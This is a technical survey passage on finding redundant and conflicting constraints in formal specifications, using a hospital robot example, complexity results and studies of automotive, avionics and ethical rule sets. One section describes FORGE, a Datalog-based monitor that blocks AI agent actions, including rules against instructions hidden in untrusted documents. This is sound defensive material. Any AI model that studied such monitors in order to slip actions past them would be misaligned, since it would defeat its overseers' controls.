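The consistency check comes before the redundancy check because two constraints can each pass the first stage and still contradict each other, which makes every other constraint look redundant. Barnat and colleagues found contradictions in their case study, a set of requirements for landing an aeroplane. The requirements for the controller's behaviour contained two contradictions, one between two requirements and one among three. The engineers dropped one requirement from each conflicting group before they looked for redundancy.

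A set of constraints can pass this check and still contain a vacuous conflict. For example, G(docked → X docked) and G(docked → X ¬docked) are consistent only because a robot that never docks satisfies both. Barnat and colleagues expose such pairs by adding requirements that at least one behaviour of the system must meet. In this example, the added requirement is that the robot is docked at some step after the first, and no system can meet it along with both constraints. A tool can generate these requirements from each constraint.

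Comparing constraints in pairs is optional, because testing each constraint against all the others also finds the subsumed ones. But each pairwise check involves only two short formulas, and a positive result shows which single constraint is responsible. Eight constraints need 56 checks, counting both directions, and 300 need 89,700. The checker can skip most of them. If two constraints have no symbols in common, and each can both hold and fail, then neither entails the other, because a behaviour that satisfies the first can be combined with one that violates the second to give a single behaviour that does both. (For finite episodes, the two behaviours must also have the same length.) In the hospital's set, only seven of the 28 pairs share a symbol.

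Dureja and Rozier (2018), in *More Scalable LTL Model Checking via Discovering Design-Space Dependencies (D3)*, compared LTL properties in pairs to speed up checking many variants of one design. Their tool looked for dependencies between the properties in each pair and skipped checks whose results it could infer. On 1,620 models of a NASA air traffic control system, it was up to 9.4 times faster than checking every model against every property. Part of that speedup came from skipping models, so the speedup from comparing properties alone must be smaller.

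Once the checker finds that a constraint is not redundant, it never has to test that constraint again, because the witness satisfies all the other constraints and will still satisfy those that remain after some are deleted. For n constraints, n joint tests are therefore enough if the checker deletes each redundant constraint as soon as it finds it. Listing all the redundant constraints before deleting any takes some extra checks, but it lets the stakeholders see the list and object before the deletions are made.

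Keeping a constraint after a timeout is safe, because an unnecessary constraint adds verification time but cannot weaken the set. Testing that constraint again can be worthwhile after other deletions have shortened the formula.

The last check guards against mistakes in the procedure or the tool. Belov, Janota and colleagues (2012), in *On Computing Minimal Equivalent Subformulas*, recommend it where users need independent certification. The checker looks for a behaviour that satisfies every remaining constraint and violates at least one deleted constraint. If that search is too slow, the checker can test the deleted constraints in small groups.

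### The hospital's eight constraints

The eight constraints are consistent, since a parked robot in an empty building satisfies them all.

C3 and C9 are duplicates. C3 fails only when a person is near and the robot is not slow, and C9 forbids exactly that combination, so C3 ∧ ¬C9 and C9 ∧ ¬C3 are both unsatisfiable. The hospital can remove only one of them, so suppose it keeps C3 and records that C3 also covers the union's request.

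C1 implies C2. The negation of C2 requires a call at some step with no arrival at that step or any of the next ten. C1 requires an arrival at that step or one of the next five, so no behaviour satisfies both C1 and the negation of C2. C2 does not imply C1, because if the robot first arrives seven steps after a call, C2 holds and C1 does not.

C5 takes two constraints. The negation of C5 says that at some step a person is near and the robot is not quiet. With a person near, there are four possibilities:

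| Robot near a person | C3: near a person, slow | C4: when slow, quiet | C5: near a person, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and quiet | holds | holds | holds |
| Slow and noisy | holds | fails | fails |
| Fast and quiet | fails | holds | holds |
| Fast and noisy | fails | holds | fails |

A slow, noisy robot satisfies C3 and violates C5, so C3 alone does not entail C5. A fast, noisy robot satisfies C4 and violates C5, so C4 alone does not entail C5 either. But in both rows where C5 fails, C3 or C4 also fails, so C3 and C4 together entail C5.

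C1, C3, C4, C6 and C8 remain, and each has a witness:

- C1: the robot arrives seven minutes after a call.
- C3: the robot passes a person fast but quietly.
- C4: the robot is slow and noisy with nobody near.
- C6: an alarm sounds and the exit stays blocked.
- C8: the robot finds its corridor blocked and stays there.

Suppose an engineer skips the merging and the pairwise comparison, tests each of the eight constraints against the other seven, and then deletes every one that tests as redundant. This deletes C2, C3, C5 and C9 and leaves C1, C4, C6 and C8. A robot that speeds noisily past a patient satisfies all four remaining constraints. Deleting C2 did no harm because C1 is still there, but deleting the other three did, and the last check in the procedure would have caught their loss.

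### Sets with more than one irredundant version

A correct deletion procedure leaves a subset of the original set that permits the same behaviours and contains nothing redundant. Liberatore, in *Redundancy in Logic I*, calls this an *irredundant equivalent subset*. Every set has at least one. The hospital's set has two, one with C3 and one with C9, and the order of deletion determines which one the engineer gets. Liberatore sorts the members of a set by how many of these subsets they belong to.

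| Category | Belongs to | Hospital constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | every irredundant subset | C1, C4, C6, C8 |
| Useful but not necessary | some but not all | C3, C9 |
| Useless | none | C2, C5 |

"Useless" is a logical term here. Liberatore points out that a repeated statement may be one that people consider especially important, or may indicate a mistake in writing it down.

The table shows the engineer which deletions need thought. C2 and C5 will be deleted whatever the order, but the engineer can delete only one of C3 and C9 and has to choose which. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines a *minimal distinguishing subset* as a group whose removal changes the meaning of the set, although removing any smaller part of the group does not. C3 and C9 together form such a group, and C1, C4, C6 and C8 each form one alone. Every irredundant subset has to keep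 at least one member of each group. The definitions also extend to sets with some members marked as undeletable, so a hospital could protect a constraint that comes from a statute.

The number of irredundant subsets can grow very quickly. Ten unrelated pairs of duplicates give the engineer ten independent choices, and so 1,024 possible results. Checking for pairs of constraints that cannot both be deleted will not always reveal that there is a choice. If a third group had written the speed limit in another form, the engineer could safely delete any two of the three versions, but not all three.

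The order of testing can also change how many constraints remain. Suppose a lawyer submits a single constraint that joins C3 and C4 with "and". If the checker tests this combined constraint first, it deletes it and keeps C3 and C4, but if it tests C3 and C4 first, it deletes both and keeps the combined one. The second result has fewer constraints but the same meaning, and the verifier will probably take about as long to check it. A constraint is most likely to be kept if the checker tests it last, so an engineer who prefers separate, clearly attributed constraints should test the combined one first.

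### Unsatisfiable cores

When a redundancy test succeeds, the engineer can find the constraints that made r redundant in an unsatisfiable core of the tested formula. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) defines a core as *minimal* if no smaller part of it is unsatisfiable. (LTLf is the version of LTL for finite episodes.) For C5, a minimal core is C3, C4 and ¬C5, so the report to the visitors can name the safety officer's constraint and the patients' constraint. If C9 were still in the set, the checker might return C9, C4 and ¬C5 instead.

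A minimal core can also reveal errors from earlier steps. If it contains only ¬r, then r is a tautology that the first stage missed. If it does not contain ¬r, the other constraints contradict one another and would imply any constraint, so the core does not show that r is redundant.

Tools for finding unsatisfiable cores in temporal logic are newer than those for ordinary logic. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) presents four algorithms, each adapted from an existing satisfiability-checking method. Two of them can return a core of the smallest possible size. If a tool returns a larger core, an engineer can shrink it by removing its members one at a time and putting back any whose removal makes the rest satisfiable.

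Long formulas can be hard to understand even after this. Schuppan (2013), in *Enhancing Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL with Information on Temporal Relevance*, labels each part of the core with the time points at which it matters. For example, G slow ∧ X ¬slow requires the robot to be slow at every step and not slow at step 1, counting from 0. G slow contributes to the contradiction only at step 1.

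Belov and colleagues show that a search for redundant constraints cannot discard everything outside a core. When the checker tests C2, the core is C1 and ¬C2. This core explains why C2 is redundant but gives no information about any other constraint. C3 and C4 are outside it, and the hospital still needs them. Discarding everything outside the core does work when an engineer is looking for the source of a contradiction.

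Belov and colleagues avoid this by negating the whole set at once. They add one statement to the constraints, "at least one of these constraints fails", which makes the result contradictory by construction. The constraints in any core of it, leaving out the added statement, entail the entire set. A core containing C1, C3, C4, C6 and C8 would show in a single check that C2, C5 and C9 are redundant. In a large set, the added statement becomes a very long "or", which makes the check hard, so as a compromise they also try negating the set one portion at a time.

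Their other shortcut, *model rotation*, changes a witness slightly to look for a witness for a different constraint. In the reduced hospital set, a fast and noisy robot near a person violates only C3. Changing "fast" to "slow" gives a situation that violates only C4. This shows that C4 is not redundant, so the checker doesn't need to test it separately.

### How hard the problem is

Liberatore's complexity results are for propositional logic, which has no operators for time. The formulas are sets of *clauses*, and a clause is a list of basic statements joined by "or", any of which may be negated. C3, C4, C5 and C9 fit this form because each imposes the same clause at every step. C3, for example, imposes ¬person ∨ slow. The middle column below lists the answers for these four constraints as a set.

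| Question | Answer for C3, C4, C5, C9 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the set free of redundancy? | No | NP-complete |
| Is a given constraint necessary? | C4 yes, C5 no | NP-complete |
| Is a given subset irredundant and equivalent to the whole? | C3 with C4, yes | Dᵖ-complete |
| Is there only one such subset? | No | Δ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Is there one with at most k members? | Yes for k = 2 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
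| Is a given constraint in at least one? | C9 yes, C5 no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

NP problems have short proofs for "yes" answers, while coNP problems have them for "no" answers. The proof that a set has no redundant constraints is a list of witnesses, one for each constraint. Checking whether a whole set is free of redundancy is therefore no harder, in the worst case, than checking whether one constraint is redundant. Dᵖ combines one NP question with one coNP question. Δ₂ᵖ[log n] allows a number of NP questions that grows with the logarithm of the input size. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than all of these, because the computer has to find a subset and then prove something about every possible situation under it.

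Liberatore contrasts asking whether a constraint belongs to every irredundant subset with asking whether it belongs to at least one. The first question takes one test, because a constraint belongs to all of them exactly when the rest of the set does not entail it. The second has no such shortcut unless some widely held assumptions about complexity are false, even though it looks like the easier question. In practice, an engineer can find an irredundant set with little computation but should not expect to get the smallest one.

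Redundancy is much easier to check when the constraints are simple. *Redundancy in Logic II* studies clauses with at most two basic statements, which is the form of C3, C4, C5 and C9. Checking such clauses for redundancy takes time proportional to the product of two measures of the formula's size, so even thousands of them should cause no difficulty.

For LTL, checking redundancy is PSPACE-complete, like satisfiability. It is in PSPACE because the test is a satisfiability check. It is PSPACE-hard because the only constraint in a set is redundant exactly when it is a tautology, and recognising LTL tautologies is PSPACE-complete. The harder questions in the table are also in PSPACE, since a computer can go through the subsets one at a time and reuse the same memory, though this may take exponential time.

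Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to ordinary cases, and experiments by Belov and colleagues gave more encouraging results. They took 300 propositional formulas from past competitions for satisfiability solvers, each with fewer than 100,000 clauses and solvable in under a second. With a limit of 30 minutes per formula, plain deletion finished on 144. Adding an improved form of model rotation raised this to 263. Running four of their methods in parallel until one finished would have solved 285. Model rotation did little for formulas whose clauses were mostly redundant, because it can only prove that a clause is needed. Negating many clauses together worked better on those formulas.

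About two thirds of the formulas had between 20% and 50% redundant clauses, and the rest had more. These figures should not be applied to stakeholders' constraints, because most such formulas come from programs that translate a problem into clauses, and those programs introduce kinds of repetition that people do not.

### Finding every explanation

The deletion procedure gives only one reason why each redundant constraint is redundant. For every constraint, the algorithm by Barnat and colleagues looks for all the minimal groups of other constraints that entail it. If somebody later wants to change a constraint in one of these groups, the engineer can see whether another group still entails the deleted constraint.

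In their aeroplane example, one assumption about the environment is that a plane that is not landing is at a height above zero. This follows from two other assumptions, that a plane that is not landing flies faster than 200 mph and that a plane is on the ground only if its speed is at most 200 mph. Another assumption is that at any time the plane is either faster than 200 mph or will eventually touch the ground. This follows from the same rule about speed when not landing and a rule that every landing ends on the ground, because a plane at or below 200 mph must be landing. A requirements engineer had written all of these, and comparing them in pairs would not have found either derivation.

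With n constraints, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of a constraint and a group that might entail it, which is 5,120 for ten constraints and 245,760 for fifteen. The algorithm usually avoids checking most of them by starting with both single constraints and the full set. If a group entails the constraint, so does every group that contains it, and if it doesn't, neither do any of its subsets. On randomly generated sets of up to 15 formulas, the algorithm needed fewer than 10% of the possible checks on average, and the share fell as the sets grew. On some sets of nine formulas, it needed nearly all of them.

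They also ran the method on four sets of requirements from Honeywell, the aerospace company. One was for a toy model of a lift, and the other three came from real avionics subsystems.

| Set | Constraints | Consistency check | Redundancy check | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoterCore | 3 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | none |
| AGS | 5 | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | one |
| Lift | 10 | 73.6 s | 9,460.5 s | one |
| pbit | 10 | 210,879 s | not completed | unknown |

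All four sets were consistent. Each of the two redundant constraints followed from one other constraint, so comparing pairs would have found them. For the lift, this would have taken at most 90 short checks, while the search for all explanations took more than two and a half hours.

The pbit result gives more reason for caution, because its consistency check took about 59 hours and 22.6 gigabytes of memory. A consistent set needs few checks, since every subset of it is also consistent. Most of the time therefore probably went on checking all ten formulas together, and each joint redundancy test uses a formula of about that length. Some of the Honeywell requirements had as many as 100 temporal operators, and some in pbit specified precise times. The hospital's constraints have only one or two operators each before the time limits are written out. Length and timing may matter more than the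 number of constraints, and engineers with requirements like pbit's may have to use only the pairwise comparison and keep every constraint it doesn't find redundant.

The choice of solver also affects the running time. The slowest part was translating the joined formulas into automata, and replacing the translator made the process several orders of magnitude faster on larger sets. These experiments date from 2015 or earlier, so current tools would probably be faster, but the number of combinations would be the same.

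### Constraints that need only hold with some probability

Everything so far assumes that the policy must always satisfy each constraint. Designers of learned policies often require only that a constraint hold in, for instance, at least 95% of episodes, which changes how redundancy works.

Suppose the hospital requires C3 and C4 to hold with probability at least 0.95 each. C5 can fail only in an episode where C3 or C4 fails. Each of those fails in at most 5% of episodes, so C5 fails in at most 10% and is guaranteed to hold with probability only 0.90. A policy can meet both requirements and still satisfy C5 in only 90% of episodes. For example, the robot might pass somebody fast and noisily in 5% of episodes, which violates C3, and slowly and noisily in a different 5%, which violates C4. If the visitors require C5 to hold with probability at least 0.95 too, their constraint is not redundant,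 and deleting it would weaken the specification.

In general, if constraints with thresholds p₁, …, pₖ together entail another, the guarantee for that other constraint is

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)]

or zero if this is negative. Two constraints at 0.975 would be enough to guarantee C5 at 0.95. Twenty constraints at 0.95 guarantee nothing about a constraint that needs all twenty. The hospital could also demand that C3 and C4 hold *together* in 95% of episodes, and C5 at 0.95 would then be redundant again.

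Subsumption is more robust. Every episode that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2, so C2 is at least as probable as C1. If C2's threshold is no higher than C1's, C2 is still redundant. But management could reasonably want the ten-minute limit met in 99% of episodes while the nurses want the five-minute limit met in 95%. Both constraints would then matter, and a tool that ignored the thresholds would delete C2. For duplicates such as C3 and C9, the hospital has to keep whichever has the higher threshold.

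### Rule languages for AI agents

Similar checks exist for the rules that govern agents built on language models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that examines each action an agent attempts and blocks any that the rules forbid. The rules are written in Datalog, a database language in which a rule derives a conclusion whenever all its conditions hold. One example rule denies an action if it sends something to an external recipient, carries sensitive data, and was influenced by untrusted input.

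According to Palumbo and colleagues, a user can analyze rules before deployment to find contradictions between those that allow and those that deny, find rules that are redundant or subsumed by more general ones, and work out when a sensitive action would be blocked. They suggest these analyses, among other checks, for rules that a language model has translated from English.

Subsumption is often easy to see in this format. If two rules deny the same kind of action and one has only some of the other's conditions, the shorter rule covers every case of the longer one. For example, in the simplified listings of FORGE's airline rules, one rule denies a cancellation if the agent has looked up the reservation and it is not eligible. Another rule also requires that the customer's reason is a booking error before it denies the cancellation, so it never blocks anything the first rule would allow.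 The second rule may still be useful if it gives the agent a more specific explanation.

Other pairs only look like duplicates. In FORGE's rules against malicious instructions hidden in documents, one rule denies certain sends if the destination does not come from a trusted source, and another denies them if the destination is missing. Without the second rule, a send with an empty destination field would pass, because the first rule would have no destination to test.

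Datalog rules can be recursive, which complicates the analysis. For example, an event counts as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, and such a chain can have any length. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the analyses are not always complete for fully recursive rules, so an analysis may miss some redundant rules. An engineer can treat an inconclusive result like a timeout and keep the rule.

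Rules can also depend on the *absence* of a fact, as in "deny a protected call if there is no approval". Deleting a rule that recognises approvals would then cause more denials. In LTL, by contrast, removing a constraint can only permit more behaviours, and the deletion procedure relies on this when it skips retests. Liberatore notes that the usual definitions of redundancy are not equivalent in logics without that property, where a set may have a smaller equivalent version even though no member follows from the others. The safe way to test a rule in a policy that depends on absent facts is to compare the final decisions with and without the rule on every possible input.

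Palumbo and colleagues report how many tool calls were denied, but not how many rules these analyses flag. On the τ²-bench tasks, FORGE blocked 93 tool calls in 600 airline trials and 153 in 1,368 retail trials, with several dozen rules in each domain. These counts can't replace a redundancy check, because a subsumed rule can fire often, each time alongside the rule that makes it unnecessary.

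## What redundancy checks find in real requirement sets, and what they cost

The hospital can delete three of the eight constraints that reach the second stage, but its list is meant to illustrate the faults. In published studies of real requirements, the overall share of redundant constraints is between 1% and 5%, although one set reached 23%. Finding them took from about half a minute to more than an hour per redundancy.

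### Turning timed requirements into one program

Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, ran the largest of these studies. Their requirements come mostly from car electronics and use fixed sentence patterns, each with an exact formal meaning. Many set limits in continuous time, so the tool uses timed automata instead of LTL formulas. Two requirements show how it works:

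- r0: once y is true, x must be at least 5 within 3 time units.
- r1: once y is true, x must be at least 5 within 5 time units.

The first subsumes the second, just as C1 subsumes C2 in the hospital.

A timed automaton is an automaton with one or more clocks. The automaton for r0 has three states. In the first, nothing is pending because y is false or x is at least 5. If y is true while x is below 5, the automaton moves to a waiting state and starts its clock at zero. The third state is for when y has become false again but x is still below 5. The automaton can wait until the clock reads 3, and then x has to be at least 5. A behaviour that violates r0 gets stuck at that point because no state allows it to continue.

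To test r1 for redundancy, the tool needs an automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours that violate r1. In LTL, negating the formula is enough, but the logic behind these patterns does not allow every formula to be negated. Henkel and colleagues therefore add a *sink state* to the requirement's automaton. Any behaviour that would otherwise get stuck enters this state and stays there. For r1, this happens if x is still below 5 when the clock reaches 5. The *complement* of r1 accepts the behaviours that end up in the sink, and r1 accepts the rest. This works because no later event can repair a violation of these requirements.

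Strict limits, such as requiring y to hold for less than 5 time units, need an extra step. The automaton would have to leave its state before the clock reads 5, so it could never reach the sink. Henkel and colleagues therefore let the clock reach 5 and count that exact reading as a violation.

The tool then writes a single program that runs all the automata side by side. On each pass through its main loop, the program picks a length of time, advances every clock by that amount and picks new values for the variables. For each requirement, the program has an error location that it can reach only when that requirement is violated and all the others hold. For each location, a program analyser searches for a run that reaches it. If the analyser proves that none exists, the requirement is redundant.

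For r0, the check finds a run that violates r0 and satisfies r1, in which y becomes true and x stays at 3 for four time units before rising to 6. The error location for r1 is unreachable because a run would have to keep x below 5 for five time units to get there, and r0 forbids keeping it below 5 for more than three.

The program includes each automaton only once, because the same automaton can represent a requirement or its complement, depending on which states the error condition accepts. A set of 700 requirements therefore needs one program with 700 error locations. If some searches run out of time, the results of the others remain valid.

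### Results for automotive requirements

The public benchmark has ten requirement sets from Bosch and one, called abz, from a published exercise on car lights and speed control. Henkel and colleagues gave each search 15 minutes on four cores of a desktop processor.

| Set | Requirements | Of these, real-time | Redundant | Timed out | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-01 | 26 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
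| dev-02 | 50 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 5.8 |
| dev-03 | 52 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 15.9 |
| dev-04 | 58 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 7.2 |
| dev-05 | 68 | 64 | 2 | 2 | 39.7 |
| abz | 83 | 52 | 5 | 0 | 23.3 |
| dev-06 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 21.6 |
| dev-07 | 107 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| dev-08 | 263 | 234 | 7 | 21 | 375.5 |
| dev-09 | 407 | 358 | 4 | 7 | 464.1 |
| dev-10 | 699 | 543 | 7 | 8 | 819.2 |
| **Total** | **1,913** | **1,558** | **27** | **40** | **1,776.5** |

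Only 1.4% of the requirements were redundant. If all 40 undecided ones were also redundant, the share would be 3.5%. The analysis took 1,776.5 minutes (almost 30 hours), or about 66 minutes for each redundancy. Up to 600 of those minutes went on searches that timed out. In dev-03, a single timeout took 15 of the 15.9 minutes.

Some of the 27 may not be repetitions. A redundancy check also flags a requirement if another one forbids its trigger, as when one line prohibits A and another specifies what must follow A. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) had already reported on this fault in nearly the same ten Bosch sets. It lists nine cases, all in dev-08, dev-09 and dev-10. Henkel and colleagues found 18 redundancies in those three sets, so up to half of the 18 could be requirements with a forbidden trigger. When that happens, the mistake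 may be in the requirement that forbids the trigger.

Henkel and colleagues also analysed eleven newer industrial sets that are not public. In one of them, dev-f, 34 of 146 requirements were redundant, and the whole analysis took 32.9 minutes, just under a minute per redundancy. The analysis was probably this fast because only 10 of dev-f's requirements are real-time, compared with four fifths of the public ones. Henkel and colleagues left the question of why so many requirements were redundant to later work.

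Checks on the three largest private sets reached the overall 24-hour limit, so Henkel and colleagues ran them again with a limit of five minutes per search. For dev-k, with 763 requirements, the first run had found 55 redundancies when it stopped, with 242 searches still to do. The second run attempted every search but found only 34, so at least 21 redundancies probably take more than five minutes to prove. In dev-i, which Henkel and colleagues describe as close to a worst case for their method, 192 of 368 searches timed out on the second run.

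Two rows of the published table contain errors. The row for dev-g gives 262 results for 185 requirements, and the first run of dev-j is 20 results short. The private sets other than dev-g have 122 redundancies among 2,622 requirements, or 4.7%, using the second run for the three largest sets. Finding them took 67 hours, or about 33 minutes per redundancy, and 403 searches timed out.

### Results for social, legal and ethical rules

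The rules that Feng and colleagues studied are closer to what a hospital's stakeholders might write. Many include an exception that begins with "unless", and their method, N-Check, first moves that exception into the rule's trigger. For example, the care robot's rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes becomes a rule about requests from users who are not underdressed.

N-Check finds redundant rules with the entailment test. To test a rule for a vacuous conflict, it keeps every rule and adds only the requirement that the tested rule's trigger occurs at some point, which here means that a dressed user asks. If no behaviour meets all these requirements, the tested rule has a vacuous conflict.

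A redundancy check cannot replace the test for vacuous conflicts. If the only other rule keeps the curtains closed for 40 minutes after a request, the 30-minute rule has a vacuous conflict but is not redundant. Without the 30-minute rule, the robot could leave the curtains closed after a request, which the other rule allows.

When a rule is redundant, its authors see it printed above the rules that imply it, with the responsible clauses highlighted. For example, the two rules about signalling imply the curtain rule. The tool identifies these rules and clauses by tracing which parts of each rule the solver's proof used. If "when A then B within 10 minutes" makes "when A and P then B within 20 minutes" redundant, the tool leaves P unhighlighted because the redundancy does not depend on it. A lawyer or psychologist can check the explanation without reading any logic.

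The tool found eight redundancies (3.4%) and no vacuous conflicts across 233 rules in nine systems. Each redundancy involved two or three rules. Four systems had no redundancies, and no system had more than two. On a laptop, the analysis took between 20 and 46 seconds per system, including the checks for other kinds of fault, and about four and a half minutes for all nine.

The rules had no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already reviewed them by hand, according to Feng and colleagues. The rule writers co-authored the study but did not help develop the tool. They quickly confirmed that none of the eight redundancies was intentional and resolved most of them by merging, deleting or refining rules.

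The same sessions made the lists longer overall. Across fixes for every kind of fault, the teams added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted 9 and merged 6. Many of the additions probably addressed the 38 genuine gaps found by a check for harmful behaviour that the rules still allowed. A team that runs all the checks can therefore expect more rules to verify afterwards.

### Later tools and studies

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) places these checks before anyone implements the rules in an agent or verifies the agent against them. It describes two complementary tools. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs, so it would miss the curtain redundancy. LEGOS-SLEEC, which implements N-Check, considers the whole set.

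Most of the recent work tries to make the results easier to act on. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) added an editor and removed irrelevant details from the explanations of conflicts and gaps. Four people from different professions tried the old and new versions, and all worked faster with the new one, partly because the editor autocompletes words. The experiment did not cover redundancy.

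In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a language model explain the errors and suggest fixes. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair rule sets with deliberate errors. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four problems within the 25-minute limit, but they fixed two of four without it. Practice cannot explain the difference, because each group used the model on its first task and worked without it on the second. Two groups are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

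Rules may also come from templates. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) generate them from a diagram of a system's goals, with up to four rules for each task. In their one case study, a network of body sensors, the checks found a conflict between a patient's withdrawal of consent and outdoor monitoring already under way. They don't report how many redundancies they found, though templates could easily produce some if two tasks overlap.

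*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses FRET, a tool developed by NASA, to look for conflicts in the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. When a requirement need only hold with some probability, FRET ignores the probability and checks the rest of the formula. This limitation matters for learned policies because a redundancy check with the same shortcut could wrongly delete constraints such as C5, which are redundant only if the others always hold.

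In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, and a solver found two of them (3.1%) redundant. In both cases, another requirement ruled out the condition that would trigger the redundant one. For example, one applies when the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit, but another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. The redundant requirement is presumably there in case the machine fails to maintain that pressure, so deleting it could be dangerous. Hall and Eiers recommend treating redundancy as a reason to review a requirement.

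They also found that a redundancy verdict can depend on the translation. When the model translated each requirement five times, 12 of the 64 requirements had translations with different meanings. One difference was whether a temperature range of 33 to 40°C included its endpoints. If another requirement allows exactly 40°C, that could determine whether one of the two is redundant. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, each had a single meaning.

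### Searching for repeated text

A much simpler method is to search the original documents for repeated passages. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues did this for 28 specifications from 11 companies, totalling 8,667 pages, in *Can Clone Detection Support Quality Assessments of Requirements Specifications?* (2010). Their tool removes common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their stems, and reports any sequence of at least 20 words that occurs more than once.

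Repeated passages covered 13.6% of a document on average, ranging from zero to 71.6%. Longer documents did not have a larger share. Juergens and colleagues estimated that the repetition added six hours to inspecting an average document, and more than 13 person-days to inspecting the longest one if three people inspect it.

In one document, only 2% of the passages the tool first reported were real repetitions, because it had counted every page footer. After about ten minutes of filtering per document, an average of 99% of the reported passages were real repetitions.

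This 13.6% is a share of the text, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.4% of requirements that Henkel and colleagues found. Much of the repeated text described screens or steps in using a program, or referred to other documents, and little of that would become a formal constraint. Henkel and colleagues suggest that their figure is also lower because their requirements come from a safety field and because people remove obvious duplicates while formalising a document. Langenfeld and colleagues' tool also compares the automata and reports identical ones before the main analysis.

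A text search cannot find constraints that are redundant because of their meaning. In the hospital's list, it would miss C2, C5 and C9. All of the hospital's constraints are shorter than the 20-word threshold, but lowering it would not help much, because C3 and C9 express the same limit differently and C5 follows from two constraints that do not repeat it.

Clone detection can find copies that no longer match. In a public specification for car multimedia systems, Juergens and colleagues found two nearly identical descriptions, only one of which warned that a parameter was unavailable. Somebody may have forgotten to update the other copy. A redundancy check might not flag either one, since they no longer mean the same thing.

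It makes sense to search the text for duplicate paragraphs before formalising it, because removing a duplicate first avoids formalising it twice. Langenfeld and colleagues report that formalising hundreds of requirements took substantial effort, with about 5,000 variables to declare for the Bosch project.

### When checking saves time

Let T be the total time spent checking for redundancy, k the number of constraints removed, v the average time needed to verify one constraint against one policy, and m the number of policy versions verified before the list changes. Without the check, the verifier would spend k × v × m on constraints it could have skipped. Checking therefore saves time when

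T < k × v × m

Dividing both sides by k gives T/k < v × m, so the time spent finding each redundancy has to be less than the time needed to verify that constraint against every version. The table below shows how many versions this requires.

| Requirements | Time per redundancy | v = 10 seconds | v = 1 minute | v = 10 minutes | v = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public automotive sets | 66 min | 395 | 66 | 7 | 2 |
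| Ten private automotive sets | 33 min | 198 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| dev-f alone | 58 s | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine systems in Feng and colleagues | 34 s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are probably too low, for several reasons. Henkel and colleagues test each requirement against all the others, including other redundant ones, so some of the 27 or the 34 may depend on each other and have to stay. People also have to decide what to do about each redundancy, which Henkel and colleagues describe as time-consuming because their tool doesn't show why a requirement is redundant. If somebody spends half an hour on each redundancy in dev-f, the time per redundancy rises from about one minute to 31. Removing redundant constraints also saves less time if the verifier proves all the constraints together, or if it can prove the redundant ones quickly from results it already has.

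Redundancy checks can pass the break-even point and still reduce the workload only slightly. Suppose each proof takes ten minutes and the developers verify 50 versions of a policy against constraints like those in the public table. Verifying all 1,913 constraints would take almost 16,000 hours. Removing the 27 redundant ones would save 225 hours, or 195 after subtracting the time spent checking for redundancy. This net saving is worth having, but it is only 1.2% of the total. The saving could approach 23% with a list like dev-f, but nobody can tell in advance whether a list is like dev-f.

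A stricter time limit would make the check faster, since timeouts accounted for up to a third of the time on the public sets, but the second run of dev-k suggests that the check would also miss some redundancies.

The better reason to run these checks is that they find mistakes. At Bosch, a tool that Langenfeld and colleagues built reported about 310 problems in requirements that people had already reviewed several times, and Bosch classified 100 of the problems as major. But almost all of the 310 were timing conflicts, and only nine were requirements that could never be triggered. The evidence is therefore much stronger for checking consistency than for checking redundancy, and no comparable study has measured how many redundancies come from serious errors.

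### How well these sets represent constraints on AI policies

The automotive sets resemble a long list of constraints on an AI policy in size and form. Several have hundreds of requirements, many of which pair a trigger with a response and a deadline. But they describe conventional devices, and their authors work in one industry with shared terms and established review procedures. Independent groups that write constraints without seeing each other's would probably repeat each other more often than these authors do.

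The rules in Feng and colleagues' paper come from a more suitable mix of people and concern care robots, drones and self-driving cars. But each list has only 15 to 39 rules, and its writers had met to agree on it. Longer lists have many more pairs of constraints that could overlap. A list of 30 has 435 pairs, and a list of 300 has 44,850. If every pair were equally likely to overlap, the share of redundant constraints would rise steeply with the length of the list, but it didn't in the Bosch sets. One of the 50 requirements in dev-02 was redundant, compared with 7 of the 699 in dev-10. This may be because each requirement in a large specification covers its own small part of the device, whereas many constraints on an AI policy could concern the same few actions.

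None of these studies covers a list of several hundred constraints that came from groups working separately and that nobody had reviewed by hand. Rates of 1% to 5% are a reasonable first guess for such a list, but the true rate could be considerably higher. Verification time may matter just as much. If proving one constraint for a learned policy takes an hour, verifying two versions of the policy is enough to justify the search, even if the search takes as long as it did on the public automotive sets.

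## Checking constraints against the world model before choosing a policy

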